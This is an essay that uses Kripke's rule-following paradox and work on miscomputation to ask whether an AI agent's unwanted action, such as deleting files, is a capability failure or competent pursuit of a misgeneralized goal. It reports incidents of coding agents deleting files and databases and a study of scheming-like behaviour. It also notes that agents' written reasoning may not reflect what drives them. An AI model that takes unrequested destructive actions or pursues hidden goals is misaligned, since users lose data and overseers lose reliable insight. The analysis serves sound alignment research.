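# Distinguishing a network's mistakes from successful pursuit of a different goal

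## A mistake or a different goal: the question and its origin in Kripke's argument

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. When a network does something its makers did not want, it may have failed at the task they intended or succeeded at a different one. Engineers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) want to know which happened in a given case, because the remedies differ. Philosophers have an older worry about whether anything makes one of these explanations true. It goes back to Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about what it takes for a person to follow one rule and not another.

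Suppose an AI coding agent, a system that writes and runs software on a user's machine, deletes files that nobody asked it to delete. It may have misread the instruction or lost track of it, or it may have had some other objective and the files were in the way. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) discuss this case in *Scheming in the wild*, for which they collected 698 incidents of worrying AI behaviour that users had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They instructed the language model that graded the posts to assume an ordinary error whenever it was uncertain. This rule makes it possible to classify unclear incidents without establishing what happened in them, and they concede that the boundary between being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals is "inherently blurred". They think limited capability may be the better explanation for some of the most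 damaging incidents, including deleted databases and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service.

The deletion is an off-target output, meaning an output that departs from what the designers wanted, whatever the cause. If the agent deleted the files because it could not do what the intended goal required, the deletion is a capability failure. If it was competently pursuing a different goal that had coincided with the intended one during training, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

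Greater capability tends to fix capability failures, but it does not fix a misgeneralized goal and may make matters worse, because a more skilful agent gets further in pursuing the wrong goal. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) applies this distinction to agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. An evaluator reads the reasoning the agent wrote as it worked and excludes harms caused by mistakes in pursuing a harmless goal. This should leave only the problems "that won't be addressed by improved capabilities alone". The method depends on the written reasoning being accurate, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that such text does not always reflect the process behind a model's behaviour. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues argue that where safety researchers should focus depends partly on whether very capable systems are more likely to fail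 by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal.

### Training and learned goals

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a network as layers of simple processing units ("neurons") joined by connections whose varying strengths are the network's weights. During training, an algorithm scores the network's outputs against a measure of success, the training objective, and adjusts the weights to improve the score; no one ever writes into the network the rule it is supposed to follow.

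Training uses a finite set of examples. Developers then test the network in situations that may resemble those examples closely or hardly at all, and users later give it inputs that no developer foresaw. The training objective usually captures only part of what the developers want. For instance, training may optimise a language model to predict the next word of a text when the developers want a product that gives people accurate and helpful information. A learned goal differs from the objective. It is the outcome, if there is one, that the trained network steers towards as circumstances change. Several different goals can produce the same score on the training examples, and the score alone does not favour the one the developers intended.

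*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour fits both the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. Suppose it then labels a cat with folded ears "dog". That is a mistake by the pupil rule but correct by the ear rule, even though the designers wanted "cat". The paper cites Kripke here, but his own example is harder to answer. One could hope to settle the cat case by opening up the network and finding out whether it responds to ears or pupils, whereas the sceptic in Kripke's example lets you examine everything and still says that the question is open.

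### The sceptic and quus

Kripke presents his argument as a conversation with a sceptic. Everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so for each person there is some number larger than any they have added. Suppose that 57 is such a number for you, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You work it out, check it and answer 125.

The sceptic proposes that you should have said 5. He does not dispute the arithmetic, and he agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. His suggestion concerns what you meant by "plus" all those years. Perhaps the word stood for another function, which Kripke calls quus:

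x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus give the same answer for every addition you have ever done. If you meant quus, and you want to go on using the word as before, then 5 is right and 125 is a mistake. The sceptic admits that this idea is wild and no doubt false, but he says that if it is false, some fact about you must make it false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* divides this demand in two. The fact has to make it the case that you meant plus and not quus, and it has to show why you ought to answer 125, so that your confidence in that answer is justified.

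Your past answers cannot show which function you meant, because they fit both. In a passage that Sider reproduces in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke writes, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples". You might then cite a general instruction you learned for adding x and y, which is to count out x marbles in one heap and y in another, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" you may have meant quount. Quounting gives the same result as counting unless the heap was made by joining two others, one of them with 57 marbles or more, in which case it gives 5. The sceptic can reinterpret any instruction that explains "count" in the same way. The explanations therefore either go on for ever or stop at some rule that, for unexplained reasons, nobody can misinterpret.

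Kripke puts "no behaviorist limitations" on the facts you may cite to show that you meant plus, so private experiences count as well as observable behavior. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten kinds of fact that his sceptic considers, including mental images, the workings of a calculating machine, the greater simplicity of the plus hypothesis, and a primitive state of meaning plus that can't be explained by anything else. The sceptic rejects them all and concludes that there is no such thing as meaning plus. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable" and tried to accept the argument while avoiding the conclusion by appealing to the agreement of a community of speakers.

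### Three objections to dispositions

Of the candidate facts, philosophers have studied dispositions the most. A disposition is what a system would do in certain circumstances, including ones that never arise. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On the dispositional view, you mean plus because you would answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57, and would give the sum in other cases too. The view seems to suit machines well, since a trained network's weights largely determine how it would respond, and anyone with a copy can run it to find out. Kripke raised three objections to this view.

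The finitude objection is that a finite system's dispositions cover too few cases to determine a single rule. Some numbers are so long that you would die before taking them in, so you have no disposition to add them. The sceptic therefore redefines his function to agree with plus wherever you do have a disposition and to give 5 everywhere else. Nothing you would ever do would distinguish this function from addition. Networks are limited in the same way, because each can take in only so much input.

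The error objection concerns people who regularly make mistakes. Someone might answer 6 + 5 with 10, 6 + 6 with 11 and 6 + 7 with 12. Most of us would say that this person means plus and keeps making the same mistake. But if dispositions define what the person means, we can't describe them that way, because they mean some other function that fits these answers and have made no mistake.

According to the normativity objection, a fact about what you will do is the wrong sort of fact to determine what you mean. Boghossian illustrates this in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) with the word "green". If the word means green, it applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to everything else, whatever anybody is inclined to say. People can be disposed to use a word incorrectly, so we cannot infer its correct use from their dispositions. Philosophers dispute how strong an "ought" the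 objection involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke told a seminar in 2021 that he had only a hypothetical one in mind: if you want to keep to what you meant, you should say 125.

### From words to goals

Kripke's argument concerns the meaning of a word, whereas the coding agent's problem, if it has one, lies in its goal. Boghossian connected the two kinds of case in a 1990 paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), by observing that the sceptical arguments exploit features of content "without exploiting any facts about the putative bearers of those properties". Content here is what a state is about, together with the conditions under which it is correct or satisfied. A bearer is whatever has the content, such as a written sign or a brain state. The sceptic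 relied only on the fact that "plus" applies correctly in some cases and not in others, and asked what determines which cases those are. His argument therefore did not use the fact that "plus" is a word.

Boghossian's 1989 paper shows that the bearer of a correctness condition need not be structured like a sentence. Any state or event will do, as long as one can ask under what conditions it is correct. He adds that "rule-following" is a slightly misleading name for the topic, because following a rule ordinarily means trying to bring one's behaviour into line with a rule one has grasped, and only something that already has states with content can do that. The underlying problem is how anything could have a condition of correctness at all. The question therefore arises for networks without anyone having to claim that the weights contain a written rule for the network to consult.

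The argument applies to goals because they have conditions of satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a desire: if you desire to smoke a Bolivar Number 3, smoking a Café Crème does not satisfy the desire. Likewise, if a network has a goal, some outcomes fulfil it and others do not. Suppose the coding agent's goal is to clear out temporary files. The sceptic can ask what makes that its goal, when everything it did in training fits another goal just as well: clearing out temporary files on machines like those in training, and everything on any other machine.

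If the agent has no goal, the deletion is neither success at a different goal nor failure at one of its own. It is wrong only by the designers' standard of correctness. A standard of correctness is whatever sorts outputs into right and wrong, as opposed to likely and unlikely, and it can belong to an onlooker. An output is a mistake in the strict sense only if it fails by a standard that belongs to the system itself.

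Only part of Kripke's argument about words carries over to goals. Reiland (2024), in *Rule‐Following II*, objects that Boghossian's 1989 discussion conflates two challenges, one about linguistic meaning and one about mental content, and notes that Boghossian has since changed his view. People use words on purpose, so the fact that fixes a word's meaning must also guide the speaker and make sense of the use from the speaker's own point of view. Mental representation doesn't have to meet this requirement, because acting on purpose already presupposes mental representation. Several of Kripke's arguments depend on the requirement, and Reiland thinks they lose their force for mental content. The finitude and error objections still apply. This division seems right for networks. Someone who attributes a goal to a network need not show that the goal guides it from its own point of view, but must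 still explain what makes that the network's goal and how the network could fall short of it.

### Induction, and the choice between two goals

The sceptic's question differs from the older problem of induction, which asks whether past regularities give any reason to expect the same in future. A developer whose network has passed ten thousand tests faces that problem with the next input, and more evidence would at least help. It would not help against Kripke's sceptic, who has already granted all the evidence. Boghossian stresses that the person under challenge has access to every fact about his own behavioural, mental and physical history. The equivalent for a network would be to grant every weight, every intermediate calculation and every output it would give to any input it can take. The sceptic then asks which of these facts makes one of the outputs wrong.

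Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models, with training data playing the role of a person's past use of a word. They too distinguish it from doubt about induction. Their first conclusion seems right: a good score on further tests does not establish that a model has acquired the rule, because the tests still cover only finitely many cases. They also take the argument as a reason to expect models to break down on inputs far from their training data, which again confuses the two problems. The sceptic makes no prediction about future answers. A network that gave the correct sum for every pair of numbers it could take in would still conform to some quus-like function. People's experience of addition is also finite, yet they do not start answering 5 when the numbers get larger.

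The question also differs from an ordinary choice between two goals. Plus and quus are the same type of candidate, and a person can follow either without error. With the deleted files, one candidate is a different goal, successfully achieved, and the other is the intended goal, pursued badly. In Kripke's terms, someone has answered 5, and we want to know whether they were following quus or made a mistake while following plus. Calling the answer a mistake assumes a standard that it failed to meet. We can't get that standard by looking for the goal that best fits the behaviour, because a goal that makes every output a success fits better than one that makes some of them errors. Kripke took the underlying paradox from Wittgenstein, who wrote that "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule".

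So distinguishing a capability failure from a misgeneralized goal requires a standard that the network itself can fail to meet. Kripke already considers several candidates, including dispositions to behave in regular ways, the design of a machine built to add, the inner procedure that leads to an answer, and the simplicity of one hypothesis compared with its rivals. Biology suggests another, since on one view a trait malfunctions when it does not do what natural selection preserved it for, and training might play a similar role for a network. Engineers often use competence as the standard. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect incapacity to become a less plausible explanation for some failures as models improve, which leaves a different goal as the likelier one. Engineers can also measure consistency, since one might expect a mistake to come and go between attempts and a goal to persist. Response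 to correction is the standard closest to Kripke's own solution, which appeals to the community, because people who meant plus will usually take back the answer 5 once somebody points out the mistake.

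## A person who forgets to carry: why regular behaviour cannot define a mistake

Smith, an invented character in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. She adds the units to get 18, writes down the 8 and forgets to carry the 1, so in the tens column she adds only 1 and 1 and writes down 2. She does this every time a sum calls for a carry. Most people would say that she is adding badly. This is surprisingly hard to say on the dispositional view, which makes what she means by "+" depend on the answers she would give.

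### One set of answers, two marks

The encyclopedia has Smith drop every carry. The arithmetic is tidier if she drops only the one from units to tens and does everything else properly. Each dropped carry then makes her answer exactly 10 too small, so her answers follow a definite function:

drop(x, y) = x + y, if the units digits of x and y add up to 9 or less

drop(x, y) = x + y − 10, otherwise

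For 19 + 19 this gives 38 − 10 = 28. For Kripke's own question, 68 + 57, it gives 115.

The function agrees with addition whenever the units digits produce no carry. If the first number ends in 0, the second can end in any of the ten digits. If the first ends in 1, nine digits work, and so on up to 9, where only 0 works. That makes 10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 55 of the 100 pairs of units digits. Each pair comes up equally often among two-digit numbers, so of the 8,100 sums of two numbers from 10 to 99, Smith gets 4,455 right and 3,645 wrong. A teacher would give her 55%, or 100% if the answer key used drop instead of addition.

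On the simplest dispositional theory, "+" means whichever function gives the answers the speaker is disposed to give. Smith's answers match addition 55% of the time and drop every time. The theory therefore implies that she means drop by "+" and that 28 is correct. This is the error objection again, and testing her on more sums strengthens the case for drop.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Boghossian imagines someone who means horse by "horse" but who would apply the word to a cow on a dark enough night, if the cow looked enough like a horse. On the simple theory, the word means "horse or cow", so the person has identified the cow correctly.

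On the usual statement of David Lewis's view, the naturalness of addition does not make Smith's 28 an error. Lewis, a philosopher, suggested in 1983 that quus is "worse by a disjunction" than plus, meaning that its definition has to say "do this, or in other cases do that", and so it is a less eligible thing to mean. Drop has the same defect. But the view is usually stated as picking the most natural meaning among those consistent with what the speaker does, and addition is not consistent with what Smith does. Naturalness may help with someone who has always added correctly. To count Smith's 28 as an error, we would have to let a simple function beat one that fits better, and then decide how many mismatches with Smith's answers to allow for the sake of simplicity.

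### Counting only some of the dispositions

The obvious repair is to let only some dispositions determine meaning. In Boghossian's general formulation, the theorist must find a property M that a disposition has if and only if it is a disposition to use the expression correctly, and must describe M without using the notion of meaning.

One candidate for M is agreement with other speakers. This works for Smith, whose neighbours carry, but it fails for mistakes that everybody makes. Boghossian remarks that if one person can mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night, so can 17,000 people just like that person. The nearest equivalent for a network is comparison with others trained on the same data, which may well share its regular errors because they are similar to it.

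Most theorists define correct answers as those a speaker would give in good conditions, so that bad light or exhaustion can explain wrong ones. But Smith drops the carry even when she is wide awake. We could stipulate that she would remember it in ideal conditions, but that gives her a habit she does not have. Boghossian, discussing the finitude objection, warns against this sort of move with the example of a tortoise. It would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but nobody thinks this gives it the ability to overtake hares. Defining good conditions as the ones in which Smith carries would be circular, as Berg (2025) points out in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, because we would be using the correct answers to pick out the dispositions that were supposed to tell us which answers are correct.

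Boghossian's 1989 argument is meant to work against any choice of conditions. The theorist needs conditions O such that, for any speaker S and concept R, if O obtains and S judges that a thing is R, then it is R. These conditions must exclude error, or the theory will count the speaker's mistakes as part of the meaning. The theorist must also describe them without mentioning meanings, beliefs or any other state with content, because content is what the theory was supposed to explain.

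Boghossian first objects that conditions guaranteeing correct judgement would make every subject resemble pain. Perhaps there are circumstances in which people can't be wrong about whether they are in pain. But we do not expect any circumstances to guarantee that a person is right about something objective, such as an object's shape. Boghossian admits that this will not persuade someone who doubts that anything is objective in this way, so he adds an argument that does not depend on objectivity.

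Suppose Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks it is a magpie. He may believe that magpies look like this, that all the birds nearby are magpies, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. With suitable background beliefs, almost any sight can lead to almost any judgement. Conditions that exclude error about magpies must therefore exclude every set of beliefs that could lead from some other bird to the thought "magpie". There are endlessly many such sets, so the theorist can't list them and needs a general way of saying, without mentioning content, which states are beliefs of the kind to be excluded. That would already be an account of what gives a belief its content, so the theorist would no longer need the dispositional theory.

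A small network trained only to add probably has no beliefs, so this argument may not apply to it. It does seem to apply to a coding agent that deletes files. The agent might delete them because it wrongly believes they are temporary, and we want to know what it would have done without that false belief. To specify such conditions in general, we would first need to know which of its internal states are beliefs about files, and what the content of each belief is.

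### Warren's normal situations

In 2020 the philosopher Jared Warren proposed a more modest theory, which does not require conditions in which error is impossible. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) describes his theory ("Kripkenstein" is a nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke presents him). Warren calls a situation normal if nothing inside or outside the speaker is interfering with her general cognitive functioning. A disposition is general if she acts on it in the overwhelming majority of some class of situations. An answer is stable if she keeps reaching it when she rechecks, so that the share of other answers tends towards zero as she makes more independent attempts. She means addition by "+" if she has a general disposition to give the sum as a stable answer in normal situations. For sums too long for her to finish, Warren counts her linked dispositions to carry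 out each step.

Warren's definition handles ordinary slips well. Warren's example is someone who forgets to carry the 1 in the seventeenth step of a long sum. In normal situations this person consistently carries at that step, so leaving it out is a mistake in adding and does not show that they mean some other function. But Smith never carries. In normal situations her general and stable answer to 19 + 19 is 28, so on Warren's definition she means drop.

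A defender could accept that verdict. Kripke says of people who forget to carry that "+" means addition "for them as for us", but perhaps we are only marking them by our own rule. Lawson (2025) notes in *Kripkenstein's Monster* that Kripke writes "I" when he says that meaning guides a speaker, but "we" or "some people" when he says that a theory must leave room for error. Lawson concludes that the demand to leave room for error is most plausible when one person is observing another. A developer also observes a network from the outside. Still, the verdict on Smith is hard to accept if she would take back 28 after pushing two heaps of 19 marbles together and counting them.

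Critics also doubt that Warren's conditions work for people who add correctly. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concerns Jones, who reliably gives the sum in normal situations. Her disposition is compatible with her meaning addition and being right, but also with her meaning any of infinitely many other functions and being wrong. The definition of normal situations would have to rule out all of these other functions, and the only condition that seems able to do so is that Jones means addition, which is the fact Warren wanted to explain.

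Defenders of Warren's theory can fairly reply that meaning addition simply is having this disposition, so there is no possibility of Jones having it and meaning something else for the conditions to exclude. But they must still explain why this disposition, of all those she has, should be the one that constitutes meaning. Guardo calls this objection the Privilege Argument. Jones is disposed to give one answer when sober and another when drunk, and she has both dispositions now, so defenders need a reason why the sober one should set the standard. Neuroscientists who locate our general knowledge of the world in the neocortex can cite patients with damage to it and images of it at work to show what is special about that part of the brain. Guardo finds nothing comparable for sober dispositions. If Warren's theory gives the right meanings, that shows only that it is not obviously absurd. Reiland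 suggests that the question of privilege may be what motivates the error objection.

Berg adds a mathematical objection to the stability condition. Suppose Jones answers 125 every time someone asks her for 68 + 57. The sceptic proposes that she means a function that behaves like quus on her prime-numbered attempts and like plus on all the others. Her answers on the prime-numbered attempts are then mistakes. Primes make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 and about 7.8% of those up to a million, and their share keeps falling towards zero. The share of Jones's answers that are wrong by the sceptic's function falls with it, so the stability condition doesn't rule that function out. One could reply that addition fits all her answers and choose the function with the best fit, but Smith scored 100% at drop by that same test.

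Warren concedes that errors can happen in normal situations, because "some rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net". Berg asks what makes them count as errors if the speaker's dispositions in normal situations alone set the standard. An occasional error is fairly easy to explain, since it departs from what the speaker nearly always does. Berg's objection is much stronger when the error is regular. He describes a person who can't tell elms from beeches and calls them all "elms", in broad daylight, while knowing that they are different trees and that the word names only one of them. On Warren's theory, the word means "elm or beech" for this person, so they are never wrong to call a beech an "elm".

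*Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* offers defenders another reply, arguing that critics have exaggerated the number and variety of exceptions. It traces the problem partly to demanding too much of speakers, such as being able to give the sum of any pair of numbers, and argues that a less demanding requirement can deal with the psychological exceptions.

Another option is to include people's responses to correction among their dispositions. Smith would presumably take back 28 once she had counted the marbles, whereas someone who really meant drop would see nothing to take back. Smith's own dispositions then give us a reason to call 28 a mistake. Berg's objection to a related proposal is that it would be irrational for Smith to change her mind if her dispositions had already settled what she meant. A defender can answer that her willingness to change her mind was one of the dispositions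 that settled it. The harder problem is to say which corrections count. A persuasive enough sceptic might talk Smith into 5, and we want to say that she would then have been misled. We therefore still have to choose which dispositions to privilege, although the choice now seems less arbitrary than choosing between sober and drunk.

### Sums already answered

Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, argues that the sceptic does not need an unfamiliar sum. Kripke said as much in a footnote. Even if you had thought of every case in the addition table in advance and told yourself what to answer, the sceptic could reinterpret what you told yourself. Guardo's version uses a function that changes with time:

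x grus y = x + y, in the past

x grus y = 5, from now on

Suppose people have answered 68 + 57 thousands of times, always with 125. Those answers were all correct whether they meant plus or grus, but today's 125 is correct only if they meant plus. Guardo then imagines a community that has already answered every possible addition problem, and its record also fits both meanings. He argues that since each answer exercised a disposition, and all the answers together can't determine whether the community meant plus or grus, its dispositions can't either.

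One might reply that Jones also has dispositions about the future, for instance to answer 125 if somebody asks her on her fiftieth birthday. Guardo doubts that human dispositions come with dates attached. If they did, he says, Jones would have to be in a state that refers to that day, and the sceptic could ask what makes it refer to her birthday and not to her wedding. This last step looks weak, because a glass is disposed to break if someone drops it next Tuesday even though nothing in the glass refers to Tuesday.

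A trained network is like the glass in this respect. If nobody changes its weights and it answers 125 today, it will give the same answer to the same question next year, whether or not anything in it keeps track of the date. So its dispositions favour plus over grus if we count whatever it would answer as right. But that is the simple theory again, on which Smith's 28 is also right.

### A complete table of answers

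A network also comes closer than people can to Guardo's imaginary community. Language models usually choose each word partly at random from a list of likely ones, which is called sampling. If the developers turn sampling off and leave the weights unchanged, the network computes a definite function, with one output for each input. For a network that adds two-digit numbers, a computer can write out the whole table of 8,100 answers. A large language model has far too many possible inputs to list, but anyone with a copy can find the output for any of them by running it.

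With Smith, we can only guess about most of this, because she gets tired, she learns from the questions, and we can't return her to the state she was in before we asked. A network starts from the same weights every time, and developers can ask it a question, change one word and ask again. So there is much less doubt about its dispositions, and the remaining doubt comes from the finitude objection.

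The error objection still stands. Suppose the table has 28 for 19 + 19 and matches drop in all 8,100 places. We now know everything the network would do with two-digit sums, but its marks are still 55% for addition and 100% for drop. Any table is a perfect record of the function it lists.

Warren's conditions help even less with such a network than with Smith. Rerunning the same input always gives the same output, so every answer is stable, and stability can't separate errors from correct answers. (With sampling turned on, answers can vary between attempts, which is why engineers look at consistency.) Normality is no easier to apply. The nearest thing to drunkenness might be a long, confusing prompt (the text a user gives the model). But if "confusing" means that the model fails to add when given such a prompt, the definition is circular, as before.

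It is also unclear which of a model's answers belong together. Berg raises this problem with the word "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. The plus sign is ambiguous too. In some programming languages it joins pieces of text, so "19" + "19" gives "1919". If a model that has read a great deal of code answers 1919, it may have added incorrectly or joined two pieces of text correctly. We can see from a table of its outputs when it gives this answer, and we may notice that it does so mostly among lines of code, but we cannot tell from the table which of the 1919s, if any, are mistakes.

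### Training as the normal condition

Warren has to explain why oxygen, which affects how people think, does not count as interference. Berg reports that Warren appeals to the situations in which our cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. Boghossian mentions a similar idea from the philosopher Fred Dretske, that the conditions that fix a word's meaning are those in which the speaker first acquired it. For a network, the natural counterpart is the training distribution, meaning the range of inputs its developers drew training examples from and how often each kind came up. Developers can specify this by pointing to a set of data, without mentioning what the network means or wants, so it meets the second of Boghossian's demands.

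Defining a mistake as a departure from what a network does in normal conditions does not account for regular errors, because networks also make them on the inputs they trained on. If a network was still dropping the carry when its training ended, then it drops the carry in normal conditions, and this standard counts that as correct. One could instead compare the network's output with the answers the developers supplied with the examples, where 19 + 19 is 38. That would make 28 wrong, but only by the developers' answer key, since the network itself is disposed to output 28.

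The proposal does worse on inputs unlike those in training, which are the ones that matter for goals. Suppose a network learned from numbers below 57, adds them all correctly, and then answers 5 when asked for 68 + 57. If normal conditions settle what is right only for inputs like those in training, this 5 is neither right nor wrong, and the network can't make a mistake on an unfamiliar input. Its behaviour in training fits quus as well as addition, so if we call 5 a mistake because the network was adding in training, we have chosen addition ourselves.

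Goal misgeneralization would be impossible by definition if we instead treated an unfamiliar input as a kind of interference, like bad light, and counted every later departure from what the developers wanted as a malfunction. Every competent pursuit of the wrong goal would then be a malfunction. An agent that skilfully wiped every new machine because that was its goal would be malfunctioning, and so would one that deleted a single folder because it had misread the name, although greater capability would help correct only the second.

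## An adding machine with slipping gears: the designer's standard and the network's own

Calling the deletion of files a malfunction implies that the agent was supposed to do something else, but it is not obvious what makes that so. A mechanical adding machine is a simpler case. Each column of digits has a wheel, and whenever a wheel passes from 9 to 0, a gear pushes the next wheel on by one. If these gears slip, the machine gives 28 for 19 + 19, just as Smith does. An accountant would send it for repair. But clerks who enciphered messages by hand often added numbers without carrying, so someone building a machine for them would want it to give 28, and they would send it for repair if its gears caught and it gave 38.

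### Kripke's machine

Kripke considers a possible answer to the sceptic, that you mean plus because you embody a machine that adds. He replies that if "the machine" is a program written on paper, the sceptic can reinterpret its symbols, as he reinterpreted "count". If it is a physical object, it has room for only so many digits, and sooner or later its gears will slip or its wires will melt. We would like to dismiss the answers it then gives as malfunctions. But a slipping gear is a malfunction only in relation to the program that the designer intended. If a designer relied on the slipping, the machine would be working as intended.

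The idea goes back to Wittgenstein. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Gandon, he remarks that if we know a machine, its future movements seem to be settled already. He asks whether we are forgetting, when we think of its parts, "the possibility of their bending, breaking off, melting". We have in mind an ideal machine whose parts keep their shape. Kripke adds that a real machine does not determine which ideal machine it falls short of. In *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), Feser points out that under a strange enough program, even a gear that doesn't stick could be malfunctioning.

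Kripke developed the argument in lectures in 1984, aiming it at functionalism, which compares mental states to the states of a program running on the brain. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) identifies the most important step as recognizing that "this machine is malfunctioning" relates a physical object to a program, whereas "this machine is melting" describes only the object. That a machine is malfunctioning as an adder, or as a cipher machine, may both be definite physical claims, and an engineer could check either. But examining the machine would not show the engineer which one to check. We seldom notice the problem because we usually know who built a machine and why. If one "just fell from the sky", we would have no grounds for choosing.

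Asking what the machine would have answered if nothing had gone wrong does not help. The slipping gears count as something going wrong only if the machine is an adder, so the test is circular. Warren's appeal to normal situations had the same problem.

Several readers who commented on Feser's post objected that an engineer could open the machine and see what it does, even if it came from an alien planet. They are right about what it does. An engineer can show, for example, that an eight-bit circuit holds numbers up to 255 and then starts again from 0, so that 200 + 100 gives 300 − 256 = 44. That is an error if the circuit is supposed to do ordinary addition, but correct if it is supposed to wrap round, as a clock does when it goes from 12 to 1. The wiring is the same in both cases, so we have to look in the manual to find out which was intended.

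### Miscomputation

Philosophers of computation use the term "miscomputation" for computing something wrongly. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classify its varieties and conclude that malfunction in the ordinary sense is only one of them. In *The Importance of Miscomputation*, Piccinini gives the example of the P5 Pentium processor, which Intel had to recall because a bug made it get some calculations wrong. The bug was in the design, so even chips with no physical defect had it.

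Piccinini distinguishes several standards for judging a computer's behaviour, including the designer's intentions, the designer's blueprint and the machine the manufacturer built. A chip that matches a faulty blueprint is correct by the blueprint but not by the designer's intentions. A chip manufactured with a broken connection is wrong by both, although it may do exactly what a chip with that connection broken would do.

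Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, distinguishes what a device computes from what it should compute. What it computes depends only on its internal structure, which determines what output it would give for each input. What it should compute depends at least partly on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions, its role in a larger system or its evolutionary history. A device miscomputes when the two differ. A device with a dead battery does not miscompute, because it computes nothing. On this view, the accountant's machine computes addition without carrying, and it miscomputes because its maker intended it to carry.

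Other philosophers deny that any machine miscomputes. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, discusses an AND gate, an electronic component that should give a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If each input is 0 or 5 volts, the gate could be built to give a high output when they add up to more than 7.5 volts. If damage lowers this threshold to 2.5 volts, a single high input is enough, and the gate computes OR instead. Dewhurst accepts that this change may be a malfunction, but argues that the gate's physical structure determines the rule it follows, so the damaged gate follows its new rule without error. Any fault lies with the designer, manufacturer, programmer or user, or is damage to the hardware. Dewhurst is willing to say that mismatches of Tucker's kind explain what people ordinarily call miscomputation, so the two disagree more about the word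 than about the facts.

Their agreement matters more here. Both find a fact about what the mechanism computes in the mechanism itself, but neither finds a standard there that it can fail to meet. Even what it computes is less definite than it sounds. The gate computes AND if a high voltage stands for "true". If a low voltage stands for "true", the same undamaged gate computes OR, since its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Fresco and Miłkowski (2019), in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, treat this as a standard illustration of the problem, and Tucker accepts that internal structure does not determine which of the two descriptions is correct. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* makes the stronger claim that nothing computes outside a context that gives it a function, and allows that this context may lie well outside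 the mechanism.

The most direct opposition to Kripke is Stabler's *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), which argues that the usual explanation of how a physical object computes a function already answers Kripke without circularity. If this is right, and we can identify a machine's function from how it runs when nothing disturbs it, then a machine whose gears slip once in a thousand turns could be an adder that occasionally fails by its own standard. But a machine whose gears always slip would presumably be a cipher machine working correctly, so its regular departures from addition would not count as mistakes.

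Networks have one standard of this kind, at least if we treat the weights as a program for the chips that run them. If a faulty chip changes a digit in its memory and the output differs from the one the weights determine, the computer has made an error, whatever the developers wanted. Engineers can detect the error by running the same calculation on a sound chip. But few of the failures that worry safety researchers are such errors. When a coding agent deletes files, the deletion is probably the result of a correct calculation.

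### Failing the designer and failing oneself

Developers intend a network to perform a certain task, but they do not intend any particular inner design. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, divide a machine-learning system into the training examples, the program that does the training and the resulting model. Engineers specify the training program as they would any other software, but the model has no such specification of its own because its behavior emerges from training. The maker of an adding machine can point to a gear and say that it should have turned the next wheel. The developers of an adding network can say that its answer to 19 + 19 should have been 38, but they never drew up a plan for its weights, so they can only compare the network with what they wanted it to do.

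By the designers' standard, every off-target output is wrong, because "off-target" means departing from what the designers wanted. That standard therefore cannot distinguish the agent that skilfully wipes every new machine from the agent that deletes a folder because it misread the name.

Some outputs that meet the same standard should still worry the designers. Buda and colleagues describe a classifier that learned to tell wolves from dogs using pictures in which the wolves often stood in snow. It labelled many pictures correctly by looking at the background. They call this an error of justification, because the output is right but the network reached it for the wrong reasons. Checking only the labels would not reveal the error.

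A human example shows the difference between failing a designer and failing oneself. Suppose a diplomat hires two interpreters. One misunderstands an insult and translates it as a compliment. The other understands it but translates it as a compliment to keep the peace. Both have failed the diplomat, who wanted a faithful translation, but only the first has also failed by their own standard. A better dictionary would help the first interpreter translate faithfully, while the second would use it to find a more convincing compliment. Suppose the second interpreter then tries to soften another insult, misjudges a word and happens to translate it exactly. The diplomat gets a faithful translation, but the interpreter has made a mistake by their own standard.

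A system makes a mistake, in the sense used here, only when it fails by its own standard, because only that kind of failure requires the system to have been aiming at or following something and to have fallen short of it. Tucker mentions that a rock can acquire the function of a paperweight. If the rock is too light and the papers blow away, it has failed by its owner's standard, but it has not made a mistake. If networks could fail only as the rock does, there would be no answer to whether an agent bungled its own goal or achieved a different one.

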